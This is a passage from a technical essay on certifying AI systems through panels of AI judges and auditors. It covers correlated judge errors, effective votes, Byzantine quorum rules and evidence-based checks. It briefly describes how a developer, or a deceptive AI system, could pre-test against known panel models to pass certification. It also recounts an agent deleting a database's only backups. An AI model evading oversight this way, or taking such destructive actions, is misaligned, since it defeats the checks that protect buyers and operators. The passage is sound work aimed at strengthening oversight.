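C(*k*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *i*)

over every *i* greater than *k*/2, where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* voters out of *k*. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of twenty-five 98%. In the earlier market of 1,000 applicants, 100 of them unfit, a single assessor that recognises 70% of unfit systems would pass 30 of them. Nine independent ones would pass about 10.

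The first premise may not hold in auditing. Like the lax certifier, an assessor can be right about most applicants and still wrong about most of the unfit ones. Suppose an assessor votes to refuse only when it has found the fault. With the 58% hit rate of AuditBench's best tool, nine independent assessors would reach a majority for refusing 69% of unfit systems. With the 22% hit rate on AuditBench's hardest models, they would do so for only 3%, because five of the nine would have to find the fault in the same system. Majority voting therefore makes weak detectors much less effective, though requiring fewer than five refusals to block the certificate would reduce this loss.

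The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, even for people who never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Such a tension could arise for AI models because they become competent by training on much the same books, websites and code, where they can also pick up the same misconceptions.

### Counting effective votes

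Statisticians met a similar problem in surveys, where ten people from one street give less information than ten people from all over the country. The standard correction works for panels too. Score each member 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right, and let *v* be the variance of that score. If the errors of any two members have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the panel's average score is

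(*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

For *n* independent members it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would average out as well as the panel's actual votes do:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges. For that panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/*ρ*, so adding more judges at this correlation could raise the number of effective votes to at most about 2.6.

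The formula does not take accuracy into account. Nine assessors that voted by independent coin tosses would have nine effective votes, but their majority would be right only half the time. Predicting how often a majority is right also requires the members' accuracy and an assumption about how their errors cluster. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, assume that cases differ in difficulty, so nearly all votes are right on some cases and wrong on others. In their model, each case has its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p* and a spread determined by *ρ*. When they sampled one model repeatedly and took the majority vote, this prediction was always within two percentage points of the result. The formula that assumes independent votes was typically off by eight or nine points.

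For members who are right 70% of the time, the two assumptions lead to very different panels.

| Members | Effective votes at *ρ* = 0.391 | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if *ρ* = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 78% | 72% |
| 5 | 1.95 | 84% | 73% |
| 9 | 2.18 | 90% | 74% |

In the market of 1,000 applicants, the panel of nine with shared errors would pass about 26 unfit systems, compared with 30 for a single assessor. If the certifier never refused a fit system, 2.8% of its certificates would be wrong, whereas it would expect 1.1% if it assumed the models' errors were independent.

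### Nine judges on a thousand sentence pairs

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference. A judge might read "A woman is buying fruit at a market" and "A woman is outdoors", then decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each pair, 100 people had already answered, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. A second dataset used the same task, and a third asked which of two hypotheses was more plausible. To check a different kind of work, Kohli also had the judges pick the better of two chatbot replies from the RewardBench benchmark. Each test had 1,000 items.

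| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, main set (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| Inference, second set (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Choice of hypothesis (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| Better chatbot reply (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

On the main set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items and all nine were right on 290. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. The formula that Yang and colleagues used fits these counts closely. With the average accuracy of 67.5% and correlation of 0.391 from Kohli, it predicts 47 items that every judge gets wrong and 288 that every judge gets right.

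Unanimity among the judges was much weaker evidence than it appeared. They all chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that unanimous labels from independent judges would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones but independent votes, and this simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy on the main set, 22 points above the real panel. Estimating each judge's reliability from the votes alone, or weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers, closed no more than 11% of the gap between the two panels on any of the four tests. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Rewording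 the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the number of effective votes, and having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Some of the judges' shared errors may come from items that have no correct answer. Of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most, and on 22 fewer than half the people supported the "correct" label. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

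Kohli also estimates that human panels have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language sets, about twice as many as the models. This comparison is biased in favor of people. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, which treats annotators as interchangeable and ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Kohli also used the human majority as the answer key, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. Mixed panels of people and models may well be more independent than panels of models alone, but this estimate is weak evidence for that.

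### Why models from different companies err alike

Choosing panel members from different companies did little to make their errors more independent in Kohli's data. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine had, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

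In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture matched more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with nothing obvious in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of such cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A certifier that chooses panel members from different companies could therefore still include two models that make nearly the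 same errors.

These shared errors also distort grades. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge and scored other models by whether they agreed with its answers. Each judge scored weaker models too high because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own provider. Models better than the judge received scores that were too low. In certification, inflated scores are the dangerous error because they lead to false passes. Excluding the developer's own models from the panel would reduce the inflation, but some would remain wherever another developer's model makes the same mistakes as the model being certified.

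Progress in AI may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a different kind of judge called a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On the 84 items where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, three ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

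Some of those repeated errors may reflect a difference in instructions rather than poor judgment. The people who supplied the answers had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges had a rewritten version that may have left out conventions the people followed. All the judges could then have interpreted the text in the same sensible way and been marked wrong. A certification panel could fail for the same reason. Nine models given the same vague requirement will probably interpret it the same way, and adding a tenth won't make the requirement clearer.

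In the 1980s, software engineers found that people working separately can make shared errors. Some had proposed having several programmers write the same critical program separately and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who were not allowed to discuss the work, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, about 126 would be expected from the individual failure rates.

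About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already removed its ambiguities. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistake. They had tested versions of only one small program, and they concluded that voting may deliver less reliability than the independence model predicts, though it could still be useful.

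*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and supports both parts of that conclusion. It had AI agents write the same launch program and tested the 48 versions that passed a first screening. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction came from outvoting a few bad programs, as the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was a broader study, in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures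 would have brought, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%.

### From sentence pairs to audits

Judging a sentence pair takes seconds with all the evidence on the page, but an audit can take days, and much of what goes wrong happens before the judging starts. Suppose nine judges read the same Petri transcripts of the purchasing agent, but the auditor never built a scenario in which the agent pays twice. All nine will pass the agent. Their errors on that fault are perfectly correlated, however different the models are, because the transcripts contain no evidence of it.

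Assessors that gather their own evidence should do better, since they may look in different places. Anthropic's investigator agent roughly tripled its success rate when many copies pooled their findings, without a majority vote. A panel of AI auditors is probably more useful for searching than for voting, because in a search one member's discovery can be enough if somebody then checks it.

Audits are also harder than Kohli's tests because nobody wrote the sentence pairs in those tests to fool the judges. A developer that knows which models are on the panel could try its system on them beforehand and keep the version that all of them approve. A deceptive system might find the same weaknesses by itself. Either would make the judges' errors more correlated on the systems that a certificate is supposed to keep out, and a test set without such systems would not reveal the increase.

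The subject also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges recognise explicit harms such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In work closer to an audit, *aipsy-judge* (2026) cites a study of whether chatbots respond safely to users with psychosis. The best single judge scored 0.75 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and the jury of judges scored 0.74.

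The figure of 2.18 should not be applied to audit panels, but the pattern behind it probably extends to them, at least where members judge the same transcripts, because it has appeared in sentence pairs, exam questions, chatbot replies and computer programs. AuditBench can't be used to test this because it used only one auditor model, so there is no way to measure whether different auditors' misses are correlated. An obvious next experiment would be to run several auditor models on its 56 subjects.

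### Better than the average judge, seldom better than the best

The value of a panel depends on whether the alternative is an average judge or the best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, the best judge scored 71.8%, and the panel scored 72.0%. Voting therefore gained 4.5 points over the average judge but only 0.2 over the best. A panel beats its best member only if the gain from voting exceeds that member's lead over the average, and shared errors shrink the gain. Kohli notes that the earlier work that made AI panels popular compared them with the average judge, which panels easily outperform.

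Juries of models have a poor record of beating the best single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models to mark answers right or wrong, and its best jury of three reached 89.61% accuracy, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. Having the models debate lowered their accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury that was significantly more accurate than its best member, whether the judges assessed criteria one at a time or all at once, and whether the models were cheap or more expensive.

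At least one panel is a clear exception. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that checks whether a product's description supports a stated attribute, such as its colour. Seven models each vote under three different prompts, and an error correlation of 0.36 reduces these 21 votes to about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still agreed with the reference labels 95.0% of the time and beat every one of its members. In a separate check, an expert overturned none of 100 unanimous verdicts, which by the earlier formula is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. The 95.0% is somewhat inflated, since for 89% of the products the reference label was accepted without human review because the panel agreed with it. The task has fairly objective answers that the models can find in the product description, and a certifier could split many of its own requirements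 into similar checks.

Finding the best judge also requires known answers, and the best judge changes with the task. Qwen3-32B led on Kohli's main set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on two others. Yang and colleagues found a different winner on each of three datasets of paired answers. Choosing the winner after seeing the results also overstates its lead, because part of that lead is luck. A panel is a sensible way to guard against picking a bad judge when one can't tell good judges from bad ones.

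A certifier needs tests with known answers anyway, and these will show which assessor is best at its particular kind of claim. If the panel does no better than that assessor on new cases, the certifier needs another reason to use the other assessors. One is that they protect against a fault or hidden bias in a single company's model. Another is that their disagreement shows which cases to examine more closely. On Kohli's main set, the panel was right on 63% of the items where any judge dissented, compared with 91% of the unanimous ones.

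### Measuring a panel before using it

A certifier can measure its panel's independence in much the same way as Kohli did.

1. Assemble new cases with known answers, with many different seeded faults as well as sound systems. Kohli's estimate settled down after 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. Judges that err on one case in twenty would need some 1,300 cases to make as many errors as Kohli's made on 200.
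2. Have each member assess every case alone, gathering its own evidence if it will do so in real audits.
3. Compute the error correlation for unfit systems and for fit ones separately. When members miss the same faults, unfit systems get certificates, whereas shared false alarms only lead to refusals. The two correlations may differ, as Kohli's judges had between 1.85 and 2.40 effective votes depending on which label was correct.
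4. Remove each member in turn and see whether the panel gets worse. Dropping any of six of Kohli's nine judges made the panel slightly more accurate. Repeated samples of one model are the first candidates, since Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among samples from the Qwen3 models on one dataset. Five votes at 0.95 amount to 1.04.
5. Test the reduced panel, and its best member, on cases that played no part in the selection.

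The fourth step should be based on accuracy, with effective votes used to explain the result. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel lowered the number of effective votes by 0.04 but raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, more than removing any other model did.

Kohli recommends caution whenever the effective votes are fewer than half the head count. A certifier can easily satisfy this rule by making the panel smaller. At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of three passes with 1.68 effective votes, while a panel of four fails with 1.84, although it is more informative. It would be better to publish the figures themselves, as Yang and colleagues suggest in asking for both the correlation and the number of jurors. A certificate might state that nine assessors took part, that they had 2.2 effective votes on unfit test systems, and that the panel caught 74% of seeded faults while its best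 member caught 72%. These figures apply only to the model versions tested, so the certifier must measure again whenever it replaces or updates a member.

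## How many votes a certificate should need

After measuring its panel, a certifier has to set the quorum, the number of approving votes a certificate needs. A panel of nine could require five votes, seven, or all nine. Some designs for AI panels take their quorum from Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of computer science known for a rule of about two thirds. That rule works well for making computers agree with each other, but a panel that has to be right needs a different calculation, and for some panels even a unanimous vote isn't reliable enough to justify a certificate.

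### Agreement among voters who may be hostile

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described the problem in terms of generals, some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The generals stand for computers in a network. A "Byzantine" computer may do anything, including staying silent or sending different messages to different computers.

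With four voters, at most one of them hostile, a quorum of three prevents two contradictory decisions from both passing. Otherwise, one buyer could see a certificate for version 4.2 of the purchasing agent while another sees the same certificate made out for version 4.3. Any two groups of three voters out of four share at least two members. At most one of those two is hostile, so at least one follows the rules, which forbid signing both decisions. The hostile voter also can't block a decision by staying silent, because the other three voters are enough for a quorum.

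Three voters are too few if one is hostile. If a certificate needs two votes, the groups that approve two different certificates may have only the hostile voter in common, and if it needs three, that voter can block every certificate.

In general, *N* = 3*f* + 1 voters with a quorum of 2*f* + 1 can tolerate *f* hostile ones. Any two quorums share at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 voters, so at least one shared voter is honest. If all *f* hostile voters stay silent, the remaining 2*f* + 1 can still form a quorum. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that tolerating *f* faults generally takes 3*f* + 1 computers, when most people assumed that three computers could tolerate one fault. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, later made the idea fast enough for everyday systems.

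None of this ensures that the decision is correct. It normally doesn't need to, because the honest computers in such a network all run the same program on the same input, and a working program gives the right answer. The guarantee fails if more than a third of the computers share a bug. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper, points out that writing the programs separately doesn't always prevent this. Such shared mistakes are the main problem in a panel of AI models.

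### Voters who follow every rule and are wrong

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, July 2026) names this failure and offers a theory of it. He and Yu work at OpenKedge, a company concerned with AI agents that run computer infrastructure, and they take their example from that field. Someone proposes giving an account write access to a live system. Several AI validators examine the same request, sign their votes properly and answer on time, and a quorum approves. But the change breaches a security boundary that the validators should have protected. "Honest" in the title means only that the voters followed the voting rules.

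He and Yu prove that no rule that looks only at votes can exclude this outcome. For a certificate, the argument goes as follows.

1. A voting rule that ever grants certificates must accept some set of signed votes, such as nine approvals of the purchasing agent.
2. Those nine approvals have two possible explanations. The agent may be sound, or it may have a fault that all nine voters missed.
3. The votes and signatures are identical in both cases, so a rule that considers nothing else grants the certificate in both.
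4. A higher quorum doesn't solve the problem if enough mistaken voters can reach it too.

Separating the two cases requires evidence beyond the votes, either an external check (such as a proof or a test with a known answer) or a measured limit on how many voters will approve the same false claim. That limit also depends on earlier external checks, because measuring it requires examples whose right answers are already known.

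Suppose a model has a blind spot that makes every copy of it approve the same 2% of unfit systems. If five copies can issue a certificate by themselves, at least 2% of unfit systems will get one. With 500 copies and a quorum of 300, the figure is still at least 2%. He and Yu call this minimum a replication floor. A certifier can get below it by giving each model fewer seats than the quorum, so that every certificate needs a second model's approval. This helps only if the second model doesn't share the blind spot.

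### Three conditions on the quorum

He and Yu keep *f* for the hostile voters and add two limits for the rule-following ones. The first, *e*, limits how many of them approve the same false claim. The second, *u*, limits how many of their votes are unusable when the claim is true, because they wrongly refuse, abstain, run out of time or answer about the wrong version. The panel exceeds each limit only with a small stated probability, such as 1%. The quorum *q* must meet three conditions.

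**No false certificate.** A false claim can collect *f* votes from hostile voters and *e* from mistaken ones, so

*q* > *f* + *e*.

**No contradictory certificates.** Two groups of *q* voters share at least 2*q* − *N* members, and at least one of these must follow the rules, so

2*q* − *N* > *f*.

**A true claim can pass.** Hostile voters may withhold *f* votes and another *u* are unusable, so

*q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*.

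When *e* and *u* are zero, the conditions reduce to the classical result. With *N* = 3*f* + 1, a certificate needs exactly 2*f* + 1 votes, because the second condition sets that number as the minimum and the third as the maximum.

The two-thirds rule therefore comes entirely from the second and third conditions. The second matters most where nobody is in charge of the count, as on a blockchain. A certifier that collects the signed votes itself and publishes a single result needs it much less, provided people trust its count. The first condition, which the classical rule leaves out, is the one that protects buyers from false certificates.

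On a panel of nine with one hostile voter and one unusable vote, the third condition caps the quorum at 9 − 1 − 1 = 7, and the second requires at least six votes. If at most four rule-following voters can share an error, a quorum of six or seven works. If five can, a false claim can collect six votes, so only *q* = 7 works. If six can (*e* = 6), the quorum would have to be at least eight, which a true claim may be unable to reach, so no quorum works.

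The certifier in that last case might add a tenth member. If the new member doesn't share the error, *e* stays at six, the cap rises to eight, and *q* = 8 works. If the new member shares it, *e* rises to seven and the quorum would have to be nine, again one more than the cap. He and Yu make a similar comparison with seven voters, using figures they invented to show the method. They suppose that seven copies of one model have *e* = 5 and *u* = 2, which leaves no workable quorum, while a panel from three model families has *e* = 2 and *u* = 1, which allows a quorum of exactly five votes. The second panel's figures look optimistic, given how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

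Measured figures can be much worse. Kohli's nine judges all chose the same wrong label on about 29 of 1,000 sentence pairs. If a certifier's panel behaved like this on unfit systems, keeping the chance of exceeding *e* below 2.9% would require *e* = 9. Even with no hostile voters, the quorum would then have to exceed nine votes, which is impossible on a panel of nine.

### Twenty-two votes out of thirty-three

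The British company CSOAI has described a council of 33 AI agents that would certify an AI system if 22 of them voted in favor. According to CSOAI's *Implementing Byzantine Consensus for AI*, each agent evaluates the request independently and signs a vote, and the system tolerates ten faulty agents. This is only the company's own description. Another CSOAI page, *The 33-Agent Byzantine Council*, lists decisions dated January 2024, two years before the company was incorporated, so the page's statistics look like sample data.

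The design meets the classical requirement because any two groups of 22 out of the 33 voters share at least 11, one more than the ten hostile voters. The other two conditions leave very little margin for error. If twelve honest voters make the same mistake, their votes and the ten hostile ones reach the 22 needed for a false certificate. If the hostile voters withhold their votes instead, two unusable votes among the remaining 23 leave 21, too few for a true certificate. With no hostile voters, a false certificate would take 22 shared errors, and blocking a true one would take twelve unusable votes.

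Twelve agents on this council could plausibly make the same error. *The 33-Agent Byzantine Council* claims 12 AI providers but lists models from only six. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini each have six seats, while Mistral, Cohere and Llama each have five. If agents built on the same model make the same mistake, two six-seat groups could produce all twelve errors. Two six-seat groups and two five-seat groups could produce 22, enough for a false certificate without any hostile voter.

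The agents have different specialities, such as ethics or cryptography, which may make their errors less alike, although CSOAI would have to measure this. But they all use the same evidence. In the workflow on the same page, the applicant uploads its compliance documents and all 33 agents analyse them within 10 to 30 seconds. If the applicant leaves out an unfavourable test result, none of the agents will have it to analyse.

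CSOAI's *Byzantine Consensus Explained* says that if ten agents vote maliciously or incorrectly, the other 23 "can still enforce the correct outcome". They can if at least 22 of them know the correct outcome, but Byzantine fault tolerance gives no reason to think they do. CSOAI seems to have moved away from the plan. Its *Council of AI* (2026) presents the company as a measurement service and says "We measure; we do not certify".

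### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

A higher quorum reduces false passes but increases false refusals, and shared errors worsen this trade-off. The table gives both rates for a panel of nine whose members each judge 70% of fit systems and 70% of unfit systems correctly. The "Shared" figures use the error correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured and assume, as before, that cases differ in difficulty.

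| Votes needed | Unfit systems passed, independent errors | Unfit systems passed, shared errors | Fit systems refused, independent errors | Fit systems refused, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 26% | 9.9% | 26% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 14% | 54% | 42% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.002% | 4% | 96% | 68% |

If errors were independent, the panel would unanimously approve an unfit system about once in 50,000 cases, but with shared errors it does so about once in 25. Even so, in the market of 1,000 applicants, 100 of them unfit, requiring nine votes instead of five lowers the share of certificates that go to unfit systems from 3.8% to 1.4%. However, the panel then refuses more than 600 of the 900 fit applicants. About 86% of all refusals go to fit systems, so a refusal is hardly evidence that a system is unfit. He and Yu's procedure therefore treats a failed vote as no decision rather than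 as a finding that the claim was false.

In an experiment with real judges, requiring unanimity worked well in one case and badly in another. For *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small language models judge short factual claims without looking anything up. Half the claims were true, and the rest each contained either an altered number or an altered name.

| Claims and rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Ratio |
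|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, two of three votes | 58.1% | 42.7% | 1.4 |
| Numbers, all three votes | 27.3% | 20.1% | 1.4 |
| Names, two of three votes | 63.9% | 11.9% | 5.4 |
| Names, all three votes | 39.4% | 3.5% | 11.3 |

The ratio of true to false acceptances determines how much a certificate should change a reader's mind. Requiring unanimity doubled this ratio for names but left it unchanged for numbers, because it halved both true and false acceptances. A unanimous verdict on a number was therefore no stronger evidence than a split one. A certifier that announced a move from majority to unanimity would have looked stricter, but its certificates on numbers would have been as unreliable as before.

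The judges also failed on questions that could be answered. Among the false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, recognised as false, Zhou and Lin found that the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with altered names. These rates are about 3 and 18 times, respectively, what independent errors would produce.

Certifiers have reason to be more suspicious of close votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied a panel of seven AI judges that checked computer programs. The panel rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close and 7.5% when it wasn't. It also accepted 53.6% of faulty programs when the vote was close and 39.1% otherwise. A certifier could send close votes for further examination, but this would miss the faulty programs that the panel accepted by a clear margin.

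The best rule also depends on what leads an auditor to refuse. In the first table, wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally likely, but an auditor that votes to refuse only when it has found a fault will miss many faults and raise few false alarms. Unanimity works much better for such auditors, because one discovery stops the certificate. On AuditBench's hardest models, where the hit rate was 22%, nine independent auditors would stop about 90% of unfit systems under unanimity, compared with the 3% calculated earlier for a majority. But if each auditor also raised a false alarm on 5% of fit systems, the panel would refuse 37% of them. Verifying each alleged fault before it counts would prevent many of these wrong refusals, since a demonstrated fault is easier to check than a general impression of safety.

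Voters should also record their votes before they discuss the case. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses a simple model of debate in which each voter moves some way towards the group's average opinion in every round. Disagreement shrinks but the error the voters share remains, and without fresh information the panel approaches a single effective vote. Requiring all five voters on a panel to approve after such a debate amounts to requiring a majority before it. The model does not include voters bringing up evidence that others had overlooked, so certifiers can still allow discussion after the first vote, then vote again and publish both counts.

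### Adding evidence instead of votes

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text for every claim, the panel accepted all the true claims and none of the false ones, which requiring unanimity had not achieved. This test was easy because the references directly contradicted the altered numbers and names. On scientific claims, which were harder, a panel of three larger models accepted 44 of 190 false claims by majority vote. Checking the accepted claims against the published abstracts cut that number to two.

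When Zhou and Lin used a crude search program to find references, the small judges accepted only about 2% of false scientific claims, down from 21%, but also only about 30% of true ones, down from about 60%. References also made the majority worse at rejecting false claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted 13.8% of these with references, compared with 1.3% without. An external check therefore protects a certifier only against the kinds of fault it can reveal.

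By November 2026, He and Yu had switched from counting agreeing models towards the quorum to counting independent sources of evidence, in a newer system described in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*. For example, a database that stops answering may have crashed, in which case a backup should take over. Or it may be working normally behind a broken network connection, in which case a takeover would leave two databases acting as the main one. Five models that read the same failed connection test can't tell which happened, but checking the machine over a separate management line might show it. Models may still propose explanations, and a fixed program then checks whether enough separate sources support them. The system also allows an action only if it would be safe under every explanation that the evidence has not ruled out.

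Certifying that the purchasing agent never pays an invoice twice might require evidence from the agent's own log, the bank's records and the suppliers' accounts. Nine approvals based on the log alone would count as one source. Three sources could still share an error, for example if they all got their data from the agent, so somebody has to trace where each one's data comes from.

The stricter approach can block every action, including the ones that are needed. In an early pilot with five models and 40 cases, He and Yu's checker let through no unsafe action, but it also blocked the remedy in all 19 cases that needed one and discarded 140 of the models' 284 proofs. They then let models correct badly formed proofs and request further measurements. In later tests, the system let through no unsafe action within its stated assumptions, and when models omitted something, it blocked the action but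 could recover. He and Yu labelled the test cases themselves. The method also needs a written model of what can go wrong, which is feasible for a database but much harder for a claim such as "no hidden goals".

### Measuring shared errors, and applicants who exploit them

When a certificate depends on votes, the certifier needs to estimate *e* and *u*. To estimate *e*, it gives the panel unfit systems with known faults and counts the approvals for each system. To estimate *u*, it gives the panel fit systems and counts the unusable votes for each. It then sets each figure at a level that the counts rarely exceed, allowing for sample size.

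Suppose a panel of nine examines 300 different unfit systems and never gives any of them more than five approvals. By the formula for a perfect score, the certifier can be 95% confident that six or more members would approve fewer than 1% of such systems, so it may use *e* = 5 at the 1% level. If six or more members approved three of the 300, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%, and the certifier would have to use a larger *e* or make a weaker guarantee. He and Yu point out that a few hundred cases cannot support a claim of one false certificate in a million. By the same formula, that claim would require about three million cases, none with more than five approvals.

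The average correlation between voters, and the number of effective votes calculated from it, can't replace this count. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), an earlier paper by He and Yu, proposed choosing the quorum from the measured correlation of each pair of voters. *The Honest Quorum Problem* warns that pairwise correlations don't determine how often many voters fail together. For example, if three voters each approve half of all unfit systems and no two are correlated, the share of unfit systems that all three approve could be zero, one eighth or one quarter, depending on how their errors combine.

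*f* is even harder to estimate because it is an assumption about how many voters an attacker could control, which cannot be measured with any set of test systems. The estimates of *e* and *u* also become outdated when a member model changes.

Even a careful estimate describes only the cases in the test, but applicants choose what they submit. Zhou and Lin first tested their panel on the self-contradictory claims. Its majority accepted few false ones, and their procedure classified the panel as low-risk in all ten trials. When they replaced the false claims with other kinds, the rate of false acceptances rose to 11% for altered names, 20% for scientific claims and 43% for altered numbers, although the panel and the rule stayed the same. New tests with known answers usually revealed the change once it was large, but the votes alone did not reveal it.

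An applicant can cause such a shift deliberately by testing its system on the panel's models beforehand. Suppose the panel exceeds its limit on only 1% of unfit systems and a developer tries 100 versions of one such system. If the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that the panel exceeds its limit on at least one version. Versions of one system are usually similar, which lowers that chance, but a developer who learns from each attempt will do better than one who tries versions at random.

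He and Yu say the certifier can allow for this by replacing the average-case *e* with a limit that holds for every case an applicant could choose, or by raising *f* to include voters the applicant might be able to influence. Both changes make a workable quorum harder to find. For the panel of nine with *e* = 5 and *u* = 1, counting one more voter as hostile lowers the cap from seven votes to six. But a false claim can still collect at least six votes, even if the extra hostile voter is one of the five who would have been mistaken anyway, so the quorum would have to be at least seven. No quorum works for that panel, and the certifier would have to find an external check or withhold the certificate.

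## Choosing panel members by risk and giving some a veto

The quorum rules described so far give every member an equal vote and assume the panel has already been chosen. A certifier could instead choose members to suit the case, give more weight to reliable ones and let a single specialist block the certificate. The most fully specified scheme of this kind is *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, which He and Yu published in June 2026. It certifies single actions by AI agents, such as deleting a set of old backups, and would need large changes before it could certify a whole AI system.

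### Approving one action at a time

He and Yu give the example of an agent that has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean backups that are still being written, and deletes the contents. Ordinary access controls allowed the deletion because the agent had permission and the command was valid, but the folder held the database's only restore points.

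Under their scheme, the agent first submits a proposal with the change it wants to make, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a log of the evidence it relied on. A panel of AI models votes, and a separate program makes the change only if the vote satisfies the rules. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu present the scheme as one way to produce certificates to which their threshold conditions could apply.

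A certificate for the purchasing agent itself would have to cover months of behaviour in situations nobody has listed, instead of one change to a known state. Panel members could not rely on a file that the agent compiled, so they would have to run audits and gather their own evidence. To measure the panel's reliability, the certifier would need complete AI systems with known faults, which cost far more to make than written scenarios. Votes in He and Yu's scheme lapse when the infrastructure changes, and a certificate would similarly need to lapse when the agent's model, instructions or tools change.

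### From the cost of an error to a panel

The scheme starts by scoring how much harm a wrong approval could do, from 0 to 1. It rates the reach of the change (*B*), the privileges it needs (*P*), how irreversible it is (*I*) and how sensitive the data are (*D*), then takes the worst of three terms:

*R*_base = max(*B* × *P*, *γI*, *λD*).

The operator sets the scaling factors *γ* and *λ*. Gaps in the evidence, scored as *U* and scaled by *η*, raise the result:

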